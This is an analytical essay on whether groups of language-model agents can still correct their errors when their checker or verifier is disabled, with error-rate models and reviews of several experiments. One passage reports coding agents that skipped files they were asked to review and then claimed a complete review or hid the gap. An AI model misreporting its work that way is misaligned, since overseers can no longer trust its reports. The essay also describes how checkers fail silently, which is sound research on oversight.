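# When the checker is switched off: can a group of AI systems still correct itself?

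## What the claim says: checkers, disabling and self-correction

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that divide a task and pass their results to one another. Most such groups today consist of agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Agents make mistakes, so designers often give one member the job of checking the others' facts, code or reasoning.

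One claim about groups of AI systems is that a group can no longer correct itself once its checker is disabled. This sounds almost obvious, but it leaves open what a checker does, what it means to disable one, and how much a group must repair before it counts as correcting itself.

### One error, with the checker on and off

Suppose a city's transport office asks three AI agents for a briefing on lower speed limits. A researcher finds studies and takes notes, a writer turns the notes into a briefing, and a fact-checker compares the briefing with the studies. The researcher finds a study of a town where serious injuries fell from 40 a year to 30, or by 25 per cent, after the speed limit was cut from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. But the researcher records the fall as 40 per cent.

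The writer has the note but not the study. It puts the 40 per cent in the opening paragraph and, because the city has 200 serious injuries a year, predicts 80 fewer. The right projection from that town would be 50, though a good checker might also question whether one town's experience applies to a city. The briefing now has a second wrong number, the 80, which nobody can look up because no source contains it.

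When the fact-checker is on, it opens the study, finds the figures 40 and 30, and returns the draft with a note that the source supports a fall of 25 per cent and that the projection needs redoing. The writer changes both figures. The checker reads the new draft and approves it.

With the checker off, the first draft goes to the transport office. Nothing in it looks wrong, because 40 per cent is a plausible figure and the step from 40 per cent to 80 injuries is correct arithmetic. If a fourth agent then estimates the savings to hospitals, it will start from 80. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls an error latent when it is present but undetected, and describes how it spreads when component A delivers a wrong result to component B, which turns it into further errors.

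The transport group is invented, but similar systems exist. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a document-writing system in which a Composer drafts text and a Corroborator compares the draft with the source documents. If the Corroborator finds unsupported claims, the draft goes back to the Composer with instructions on what to fix. Otherwise it goes to a Critic, which judges the argument without access to the sources. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a system with a planner, a researcher, a writer and a Verifier that reviews the work of the other three.

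### What a checker does

Here, a worker is any system in the group that produces answers, code, plans or actions. A checker is a system or program for judging the workers' output. People also call it a verifier, monitor, reviewer or judge, depending on the field.

A checker need not be a language model. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) distinguishes a gate, which is ordinary program logic such as a compiler or a test runner, from a judge, which is a model that answers a question no gate can settle. A gate always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it passes any error its rule does not cover. For example, a rule that every figure in the briefing must have a citation would have passed the 40 per cent figure.

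The fact-checker in the example did three separate jobs: it detected an error, explained that the study's own figures give 25 per cent, and blocked the draft and sent it back. Some checkers do only some of these jobs. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training groups of agents, the verifier's prompt requires a closing verdict of "approve" or "reject", and a bare "reject" would give the worker very little idea where to look. The fact-checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels each statement in a report Right, Wrong or, when there is too little evidence to decide, Unknown. Its purpose is to grade reports, so it detects errors but doesn't block anything.

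Whether a group can block an error depends more on how the group is set up than on how capable the checker is. Afoud and Wu count a verification step as genuine only if its verdict is binding, meaning that a controller enforces it and the worker cannot treat it as advice. If the worker is allowed to override the checker, the group can detect and diagnose an error but cannot block it, so the error can go out even when the logs describe it accurately.

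The checker normally does not make the repair itself. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of a fault into verification, diagnosis and correction, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly divides self-correction in language models into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In the transport group, the writer made the corrections. With the fact-checker switched off, the writer could still replace 40 with 25 if anything prompted it to. But the group has lost the fact-checker's prompt and the barrier that held the draft back until somebody acted on it.

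### Four ways to be without a checker

"Disabled" covers several situations, and the group's prospects differ between them.

The designers may never have built in a checker. Afoud and Wu argue that this is normal for agents that use the widespread ReAct pattern, in which a single model alternates between writing out a thought and taking an action. In their account, the same model chooses the strategy, carries it out and judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside its loop can reject the output. It is a stretch to call a checker disabled if it never existed. But a group designed to run without one may have other protections, which a group that has just lost its checker will lack.

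Somebody may also remove the checker with everyone's knowledge, for an upgrade or to save money. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of deliberate interruption a planned outage, as opposed to one that follows a failure. The operators can prepare for it by pausing the work, bringing in a human reader, or telling the workers to take more care.

A checker can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented case. Its system searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory and submitted finished attempts to three verifiers, each a different language model. All three had to approve. In 10 of the 12 rounds of verification, one of the three returned an error or an answer that the software could not parse. The software recorded this as a refusal to approve, so even a correct proof would have failed in those rounds.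 The runs finished normally, and the stored results looked exactly as they would have if all three verifiers had evaluated the proof and rejected it.

That system failed closed, meaning that nothing could pass while the checker was down. The transport group failed open, so its work went on unchecked. The claim about self-correction mostly concerns groups that fail open, because their errors get out. A system that fails closed blocks errors, but it blocks good work too.

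Finally, a checker may run and return verdicts on time but judge badly. In three of the twelve rounds that Xu and colleagues recorded, the verifier built on Google's Gemini approved an attempt that the one built on OpenAI's GPT rejected. No expert has ruled on the three attempts, but a proof is either acceptable or not, so one of the two verdicts was wrong in each case. A checker also judges badly when it checks less than its verdict implies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80 per cent of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

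A checker fails silently when it stops working or judges badly and nothing in the group reports the problem. If it stops, somebody could in principle notice the gap, such as a missing review or an empty field, but a checker that judges badly still issues an approval, which may discourage anyone from looking again.

### What would count as correcting itself

The "self" in "self-correct" refers to the group, which can repair an error in more than one way. The researcher might reread its own note and see the slip. The writer might ask for the study and notice that 40 and 30 do not give 40 per cent. The second would be peer correction, in which workers find and repair one another's errors without a dedicated checker.

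The prompt might also come from outside the workers' own judgment, from a test result, a measurement or a person's report. Any such information about correctness is an external signal. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, compares well-known systems by the feedback they use. In CAMEL, where agents play roles and converse, the feedback is the partner's agreement, which is another worker's opinion. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the feedback is whether the code passes its tests. A failed test is an external signal, and it stays failed even if every worker approves of the code.

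How readily such signals arrive depends on the work. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can check software automatically and its errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it, and a long-range plan may have no right answer to compare it with. The transport briefing is one of the harder cases, because a wrong percentage doesn't make anything crash.

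Whether a repair prompted by an external signal counts as *self*-correction is a matter of definition, but it makes sense to count it if the workers make the repair. A programmer who fixes a bug after a failed test, for example, has corrected her own work. Excluding such repairs would make the claim easier to defend, but it would no longer address whether the errors remain. The checker may also be the source of the signal. If it is a test runner, switching it off removes the test results too, unless the workers can run the tests themselves.

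That leaves "unable", which has two readings.

On the strong reading, no error is ever repaired once the checker is down. A single repaired error refutes this, and the repair need not be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues note that an error can disappear because something overwrites it before it does any harm. If the transport office asks for a shorter briefing and the writer happens to cut the paragraph containing the 40 per cent figure, the error is gone without anyone having found it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, describe something similar in single agents. In their example, an agent already knows which of two products meets the user's requirements but keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually recovers by picking the right product, without any sign of having recognised its error.

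On the weak reading, the group still repairs some errors, but they arise faster than it repairs them, so the number of uncorrected errors grows. Whether that number grows without limit or levels off depends on the repair rate, which is the chance that an error already in the work is removed in one step. This reading is closer to how engineers think. Avižienis and colleagues observe that systems usually do fail, and they count a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Neither reading covers a group that loses its checker and lets through more errors than before, but still repairs them as fast as it makes them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adopts safety engineering's distinction between degrading gracefully and failing abruptly under strain. Such a group would have degraded gracefully, because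 it would perform worse than before but could still correct itself.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the claim can now be set out in full.

1. The checker supplied most of the group's correction.
2. Workers cannot reliably find their own errors.
3. Workers cannot reliably find one another's errors.
4. Nothing else supplies a corrective signal.
5. Nobody notices the loss, so nobody restores the checker or stops the work.

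Therefore, once the checker is disabled, the group cannot correct itself.

Premises 2 to 5 each rule out one way the error in the 40 per cent figure might have been caught. The researcher does not notice its own mistake, and the writer does not notice it either. No test fails, and no traffic engineer calls to question the figure. The person who sends out the briefing does not ask why it arrived without a fact-check. Some researchers hold views close to two of these premises. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) asserts that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. It also objects to groups of debating agents because all the debaters typically run on the same underlying model. This objection is relevant to premise 3 because systems built alike may be prone to shared errors, which are mistakes they make or miss together more often than would happen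 by chance.

The premises as stated do not imply the strong reading. Workers who cannot *reliably* find errors may still find one occasionally, and one is enough to refute the strong reading. It follows only if workers never find their own or one another's errors, no external signal ever reaches them, nobody ever restores the checker, and no error ever disappears by luck. The last condition is not among the listed premises. The strong reading does not depend on premise 1, because a group with no other way to repair errors will repair nothing, however much or little the checker used to contribute. Premise 1 adds only that the loss of the checker is to blame.

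For the weak reading, "reliably" is about the right strength, but premises 2, 3 and 4 have to be taken together because self-correction depends on the total repair from workers and external signals. Each source might repair too little on its own and the total still be enough, provided that the sources do not all miss the same errors. Premise 4 might also be false as stated, because a test fails now and again, while the total repair stays too small to keep up with the errors.

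Premise 1 matters here, but "most" is not quite the right threshold. A group that was correcting errors as fast as it made them will fall behind only if the checker contributed more than the group could spare. A group with little to spare might fall behind after losing a checker that made a tenth of the catches, while another might lose a checker that made most of them and still keep up because its workers start catching more. Premise 1 doesn't apply to a group that never had a checker, so the claim becomes a comparison with a similar group that has one.

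Both readings require something like premise 5, because if an operator notices within the hour and restores the checker, errors accumulate only for that hour, and the restored checker may catch many of them afterwards. But the premise conflates nobody noticing the problem with nobody fixing it. If somebody removes the checker openly, everyone notices, so the premise is false as worded, yet the team may carry on without the checker to meet a deadline. The argument requires only that the work continues and the checker stays off. Ignorance is one possible reason for this, and the most likely one when the checker is still running but judging badly, since approvals keep arriving and nobody has an obvious reason to doubt them.

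## How a checker changes the error rate

How much a group loses when its checker is switched off depends on how often the workers err, how many errors the checker fixes, net of any it introduces, and how many errors the group fixes without it. Two simple mathematical models combine these quantities and define the strong and weak readings exactly. Both are illustrations, and their numbers are hypothetical unless they come from a named study.

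### One pass through the checker

Suppose a worker produces an output, the checker reads it once, and the worker redoes whatever the checker flags. The output then goes out, whether or not the repair worked. Five rates determine the result:

- e, the error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong before checking
- d, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags
- r, repair success: the share of flagged wrong outputs that the worker then makes right
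- f, the false alarm rate: the share of correct outputs that the checker flags
- h, the spoil rate: the share of those wrongly flagged outputs that the worker ruins while trying to fix them

A wrong output stays wrong unless the checker flags it and the worker repairs it, and the chance of both is dr. A correct output goes wrong only if the checker flags it and the worker spoils it, and the chance of that is fh. So the final error rate is

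e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fh

In this example, a worker errs 20 per cent of the time, and a checker has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The worker fixes half of the flagged outputs that are wrong and spoils one in ten of those that are correct. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 start out wrong. The checker flags 160 of these and the worker fixes 80, which leaves 120 wrong. The checker also flags 80 of the 800 correct outputs, and the worker spoils 8. The group therefore sends out 128 wrong outputs, or 12.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the checker is off.

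The checker missed only 40 of those 128 errors and flagged another 80 that the worker failed to repair. A perfect detector would lower the final error rate to 10.8 per cent, whereas raising repair success from 50 to 80 per cent would lower it to 8 per cent. The share of errors fixed is the detection rate times the repair rate, so the weaker of the two limits what the checker can achieve.

The feedback a checker gives helps explain why two studies seem to disagree. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, conclude that detecting errors is the bottleneck, while Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, concludes that repairing them is. In the chemistry study, the checker looked up each claim in a database and gave the worker the correct value, so repair was easy. Hegde's worker received a diagnosis of its mistake but not the correct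 answer, and its second attempt was usually wrong too.

Polat and colleagues derive the same formula as above. Of the molecular formulas that their language models committed to, 22 per cent were wrong. With the measured detection rate of 82 per cent and repair success rate of 97 per cent, the calculation gives an error rate of 4.5 per cent after checking, and they observed 4 per cent. This match is weak evidence for the calculation, because the rates came from the same experiment and the calculation does little more than count the errors that remain. It is more useful for estimating the effect of changing one of the rates.

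A group can get more out of the same checker by making the worker start again until the checker approves. In the example, the checker approves 720 correct first attempts and 40 wrong ones, so 5.3 per cent of approved work is wrong. Retrying keeps the error rate at that level only if every new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, which is doubtful when a worker keeps failing on the same hard question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures the benefit of this procedure as the accuracy of approved work minus the worker's accuracy, which is 14.7 percentage points in the example, and treats this difference as an upper bound.

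### When checking does harm

Now suppose a better worker, which errs only 5 per cent of the time, has a poor checker, which flags half of the wrong outputs and half of the correct ones, as a coin toss would. Repairs fix a wrong output 30 per cent of the time and spoil a correct one 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the worker fixes 7 or 8 of the 50 wrong ones, but it also reworks 475 correct ones and spoils about 24 of them. The error rate rises to 6.6 per cent, so switching this checker off would bring it back down to 5 per cent.

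A checker reduces the error rate when the group repairs more than it spoils:

edr > (1 − e)fh

Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e > fh / (dr + fh)

The first checker breaks even at a worker error rate of 2.4 per cent, far below its worker's actual 20 per cent. The coin-toss checker breaks even at 14.3 per cent. Even a coin toss would help a worker that was wrong more often than that, because its repairs succeed more often than they do damage. Checking can only lower the accuracy of a worker that never errs. Polat and colleagues say this is why the strongest models they tested lost a little accuracy on physical constants, where there was almost nothing to correct.

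Hegde states the same condition in terms of the checker's precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong. Acting on the flags reduces errors only if precision is above h / (r + h), where r is the share of flagged wrong answers that a second attempt repairs and h is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Hegde tested this with an old, weak language model on 1,319 school mathematics questions. The checker flagged 473 wrong answers and 67 right ones, and the model's second attempt replaced each of them. The second attempts repaired 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the right ones. The checker's precision was 87.6 per cent, just above the break-even value of 85.9 per cent, and the net gain of 8 correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

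For the claim about disabled checkers, premise 1, that the checker supplied most of the group's correction, therefore needs evidence of net repair. A long log of flagged errors is not enough, because a checker can produce one even when the group would do as well or better without it.

### Errors that stay in the work

The one-pass model ends when the output leaves the group. But groups often keep working on the same document or program for many steps, so somebody may repair an old error later, and a correct passage may go wrong in a rewrite. Let x(t) be the share of the work that is in a wrong state after t steps. In each step, a correct item goes wrong with probability u, the new-error rate, and a wrong item is put right with probability p, the repair rate. Then

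x(t+1) = x(t)(1 − p) + (1 − x(t))u

The share stops changing when the errors repaired in a step equal the new ones, that is, when xp = (1 − x)u. So it settles at

u / (u + p)

The table shows what happens when all the work starts out correct and the new-error rate is 5 per cent.

| Repair rate p | Wrong after 5 steps | Wrong after 20 steps | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
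| 0.05 | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 0 | 23% | 64% | 100% |

On the strong reading, disabling the checker makes p equal to zero, and errors slowly accumulate until all the work is wrong. On the weak reading, p is above zero but below u, so errors arise faster than the group removes them until more than half of the work is wrong. If p equals u, the share of wrong work settles at one half. After five steps, the bottom two rows of the table are nearly the same, so a short experiment could hardly distinguish a group that repairs a little from one that repairs nothing.

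A group can meet the threshold of one half and still be wrong too often for practical use. With p at 0.10, the weak reading does not apply, but the group settles at 33 per cent wrong, which is far too high for a transport briefing. Anyone using the model in practice should first choose a tolerable error share and then work out the repair rate it requires. To keep the share at 10 per cent, p has to be nine times u.

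*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) applies the same equation to networks of people and language models, and splits the repair rate into internal correction and detection from outside, which separates the checker's contribution from the rest. Suppose the workers remove 5 per cent of existing errors in each step and the checker independently removes 42 per cent. Together they remove about 45 per cent, as in the top row of the table. With the checker switched off, the group removes only 5 per cent, as in the middle row, and the share of wrong work settles at 50 per cent. If the workers removed 20 per cent by themselves, it would settle at 20 per cent.

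The error rate takes several steps to change. If the first of these groups loses its checker when 10 per cent of its work is wrong, the share rises to 26 per cent after five steps. If an operator then restores the checker, the share falls to 12 per cent within three more steps. Premise 5 has to rule out this recovery, which is possible only if the checker can still reach the errors when it returns.

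The same equation covers a checker that goes over finished work repeatedly, with p = dr and u = fh. The error rate then settles at fh / (dr + fh), the break-even rate from the one-pass model. The first checker would gradually lower its worker's error rate from 20 per cent towards 2.4 per cent, while the coin-toss checker would raise its worker's error rate from 5 per cent towards 14.3 per cent. Both results assume that the rates stay the same from pass to pass, although in practice the checker probably fixes the easy errors first.

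Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* by asking language models to reconsider their own answers for five rounds. Accuracy followed the predicted curve closely across a range of models and tasks, and it converged on the same final level even when they changed the starting accuracy. The models had no outside feedback, so the experiments support the shape of the curve but do not show how it would change when a group loses a separate checker.

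### Why multiplying success rates misleads

A common shortcut for estimating the chance of completing a long task is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does the same calculation with 99 per cent success per step, where the chance that all steps succeed falls below one half at 69 steps, but uses it only as a baseline.

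One reason for caution is that the product leaves out repair. In all three rows of the table, an item has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without ever going wrong. Yet with p at 0.45, about 90 per cent of items are right at the end, because the group has repaired most of those that went wrong.

The product is also misleading when later steps reuse earlier output. In the transport briefing, the writer's arithmetic was correct but started from the researcher's wrong percentage. An agent estimating hospital savings might then calculate correctly from the writer's wrong projection. Scored separately, the three steps count as one failure and two successes, but all three outputs are wrong. Errors compound when one mistake makes later outputs wrong, even if the later steps add no new mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that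 in 84.1 per cent of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

An error can also make further errors more likely. In the same study's software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong. If errors occurred independently at that average rate, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row would be 37 per cent. But for an agent that has just taken a correct step, the chance that the next 20 are also correct is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54 per cent. So more runs have no errors than if errors were independent, while runs with one error tend to have several.

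Part of this pattern may arise because hard tasks cause both the first mistake and the next. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes an experiment that gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, then inserted wrong outputs into their history. Their later accuracy fell, so the earlier errors themselves caused some of the later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. It estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20 to 48 per cent of agent failures, depending on the benchmark, though it notes that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

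The many-step model leaves out this effect because it keeps u at 5 per cent however much of the work is already wrong. Suppose instead that u rises steadily from 5 per cent when all the work is right to 45 per cent when all of it is wrong. With p at 0.45, the share of wrong work then settles at 25 per cent instead of 10. With p at 0.05, it settles at 89 per cent instead of 50. A group with p at 0.10, which looked safe from the weak reading, ends up with 78 per cent of its work wrong. Comparing the repair rate with the error rate in clean work can therefore make a group look more robust than it is.

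### Shared errors and lasting damage

The 45 per cent example adds the workers' repair to the checker's, which assumes that the workers and the checker miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the combined repair rate is lower. Gutiérrez shows that adding checkers with the same blind spot cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level.

Both models also count every error as equally serious. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for the larger number. In x(t), the misreading would count the same as a misspelt product name, even though only the misreading would commit the company to millions in unnecessary purchases.

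A later correction cannot always undo the harm either, since the suppliers may refuse to take the materials back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allows for this with a third state, irreversible failure. In its illustration, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run containing an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good at each step. Without any recovery, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If a run containing an error also has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 per cent survive. Even with recovery, every run would fail if it went on long enough, because a run cannot leave the third state.

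## Experiments with and without a checker

Premise 1 is that the checker supplied most of the group's correction. The direct test is to run the same group on the same tasks with and without its checker, and count the remaining errors. Few experiments do exactly this. Researchers more often add a checker to a group that never had one, or compare groups that differ in several ways at once. Their results range from very large gains to clear losses.

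### Adding a checker to a group with a faulty member

The largest gains come from experiments in which researchers sabotage one of the workers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this to six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The work dates from 2024, and both models are far weaker than current ones. In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so it would make subtle mistakes. In others they intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones. The other agents did not know about the sabotage.

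The damage depended on how the group was organised. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 per cent in flat groups, where the agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical groups, which have an agent above the others. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical groups, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of sabotage, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical groups did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

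They then tried two remedies. The Inspector is an extra agent that acts as a checker, reading every message and correcting any errors it finds before passing the message on. The Challenger is an addition to every worker's instructions, not an extra agent. It allows workers to question what they receive, which makes it a form of peer correction. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that one linear group of an analyst, a coder and a tester solved with each remedy.

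| | Neither | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The study's best-known figure, a recovery of 96.4 per cent, comes from the middle row. The faulty coder lowered the group's performance by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them. The figure is therefore a share of lost performance, although the abstract describes it as a share of errors.

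A checker can supply nearly all of a group's correction or very little of it, depending on what else the group has. With a rewritten coder, the Inspector alone raises the group from 43.3 to 74.4 per cent, so switching it off would lower the result by 31 points. Taken alone, this strongly supports premise 1. But if the workers are already allowed to challenge one another, the Inspector adds only 4.3 points, and with inserted errors only 1.8.

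Without sabotage (top row), the group failed on nearly a quarter of the problems. Adding the Inspector made almost no difference, and adding the Challenger made the result slightly worse. So the Inspector was good at undoing errors that the researchers had planted but not at fixing the ones the group made by itself. One possible reason is that an inspector built on a similar model has difficulty with the same problems. A test with planted errors therefore probably overstates how much worse an ordinary group would do without its checker.

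This group also had a checker before anyone added the Inspector. Its tester used a compiler and produced the final result, and inserted syntax errors did the group little harm. But code with the wrong logic can still compile, and the group lost more than 30 points when its coder was faulty.

### What "amplified 17.2 times" means

A more widely quoted result seems to show much greater harm from a missing checker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, the agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work, reviews the results and combines them. The study reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised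 groups.

The first version of the paper, with 180 configurations, defines the measure behind the 17-fold figure as the group's error rate divided by the single agent's error rate, and calls this a relative failure probability. In a summary for Google Research with almost the same title, Kim and Liu (2026) describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. That description encourages the obvious interpretation that 17 times as many errors reach the final output when nobody reviews the work.

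The figures cannot be ratios of failed tasks. In the latest version, which covers 260 configurations, the single agents succeed on 46.6 per cent of tasks and fail on 53.4 per cent, so no group could fail 17 times as often. The independent groups fail on 63.0 per cent, or 1.18 times as often as the single agents, and the centralised groups fail on 53.7 per cent, or 1.01 times as often.

The latest version keeps the figures 17.2 and 4.4 but changes what they mean. They are now a trace-level measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and Kim and colleagues obtain them by analysing the text of the agents' logs. A separate task-level measure covers failed tasks. The new version uses six benchmarks instead of four, but it applies a single amplification value per type of group to all six, so the larger number of configurations doesn't confirm the 17.2. Amplification also did little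 to predict success. Its main effect was indistinguishable from zero once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other features of coordination, and they attribute the differences between groups mainly to efficiency and overhead.

The same paper makes a more useful comparison. Groups in which an orchestrator or the agents' peers examined the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent groups made 4.6 per cent more. Agents in independent groups left out something already established in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent under an orchestrator. The difference was smaller for numerical errors that build up over a calculation, at 23.2 compared with 18.3 per cent. Review also introduced a kind of error that independent groups cannot make, because agents that exchange messages can misunderstand them. This happened in 1.8 per cent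 of cases under an orchestrator.

The paper bases its error categories on a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who identified 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. These fall under three headings: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. Verification can fail even in a group that has a checker. The number of verification failures does not show how many a better checker would have prevented, because some of those groups might then have failed for another reason.

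The orchestrator's value depended on the task. On Finance-Agent, a set of tasks for a junior financial analyst, centralised groups succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and single agents 34.9 per cent. On PlanCraft, which involves planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, centralised groups 28.2 per cent and independent groups 17.0 per cent. The orchestrator was better than no review there, but it didn't make up for the harm done by using a group. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, the orchestrator was worse than no review, with centralised groups succeeding 27.8 per cent of the time and independent groups 35.0 per cent. Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per model, so that gap may be partly chance.

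None of these comparisons isolates the effect of checking. The orchestrator also divides up the work and writes the final answer, and the centralised groups took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for the independent groups. Groups whose agents debated as equals had no orchestrator, yet succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the centralised groups.

### Who made the repairs

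Recording the answer at each stage shows more about premise 1 than the final score does. Barrak (2025) did this for groups of three agents in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result and can change it. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations.

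Barrak defines a repair as a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and harm as the reverse. As a critic, GPT-4o had a repair rate of 5.20 per cent and a harm rate of 0.89 per cent. Claude's rates were 3.04 and 1.90 per cent, and Gemini's were 2.66 and 0.25 per cent. The rates look small because they are shares of all the questions, including those that needed no repair. Barrak describes them as aggregated across all the experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval, a benchmark built from public examinations. These counts also add up exactly to the final accuracies Barrak reports for that benchmark.

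The counts show who did the correcting. The eight groups answered 263 AGIEval questions each, or 2,104 in all.

| Stage | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 (17.9%) |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 (13.6%) |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 (10.8%) |

The critics come last, and the executors never see their verdicts. If the critics had been switched off, the executors' answers would have gone out as they were, with an error rate of 13.6 per cent instead of 10.8. The critics made 59 of the 149 net repairs, or 40 per cent. The executors, whose job was to do the work and not to check it, made the other 90, so premise 1 is false for these groups.

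The critics still improved the answers overall. They repaired 27 per cent of the wrong answers they received and spoiled 1 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, critics repair more answers than they spoil when more than about 3.7 per cent of the answers they receive are wrong, and the actual share was 13.6 per cent. The Claude critics helped least, repairing 16 answers and spoiling 10.

An executor's repair rate depends partly on its planner, because an agent can repair only the errors it receives. Barrak therefore goes too far in treating the rates as a guide to each model's aptitude and recommending that roles be chosen accordingly. Claude has by far the highest repair rate as an executor, 10.01 per cent, but one of its three planners was GPT-4o, which was wrong on about 40 per cent of AGIEval questions. Gemini's rate as an executor was 1.27 per cent, but it never followed GPT-4o,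 and in two of its three groups it followed another Gemini. Gemini planners were wrong only 7 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would give every executor the same wrong answers.

The study also compares these "accountable" pipelines, which have a structured handover between roles, with simple ones in which three models revise an answer in turn. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on a set of programming questions rose from 61.4 per cent in the simple pipeline to 97.6 per cent in the accountable one. Little of this gain came from the critic, because Claude's first answers as a planner were already right 96 per cent of the time on those questions, before any review. The structure or the wording of the instructions must have produced nearly all of the gain.

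On logic questions, the accountable version was no better than the simple one, either with three Claudes or with three GPT-4os. Three GPT-4os in the accountable version got 71.4 per cent of these questions right, the same as GPT-4o's average as planner, so two further passes by the same model seem to have produced no net improvement. But on AGIEval, three GPT-4os reached 77 per cent, while GPT-4o planners averaged only about 60.

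### Small gains, no gains and losses

When researchers add a checker to a working group without changing its members, the effect is usually modest. *AgentDropoutV2* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) places a checker between agents that solve mathematical problems together. The checker compares each message with up to five descriptions of errors, which a stronger model wrote from earlier failures. If the message passes too few of these tests, the agent must redo it using the checker's comments. If repeated attempts fail, the checker discards the message so that no other agent can build on it.

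The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 6.39 percentage points in mathematics, which is the difference between a group with the checker (53.69 per cent) and a single agent (47.30 per cent). The same group scored 50.86 per cent without the checker, so more than half of the gain came from having a group. Removing only the checker lowered the score by 2.83 points in this group and by 1.76 points, from 53.50 to 51.74, in a second group whose agents always worked in the same order.

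Even these gains are less reliable than they look. Each average gives nine benchmarks equal weight, and two are competition exams with only 30 questions each. The second group solved one more question on each exam with the checker on, which accounts for 0.74 of its 1.76-point gain. It did slightly worse with the checker on three of the nine benchmarks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, gained more from the same checker, 3.73 points, but did worse on one set of olympiad problems.

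Wang and colleagues tested other checking methods on the same two groups. Asking the agents to review and revise their own output made no difference to one group's score and lowered the other's by 2 points. A trained scoring model, which picked the best of three candidate outputs at every step, lowered one group's average by a quarter of a point and raised the other's by about one point. So a group that loses a checker of this kind might not get any worse.

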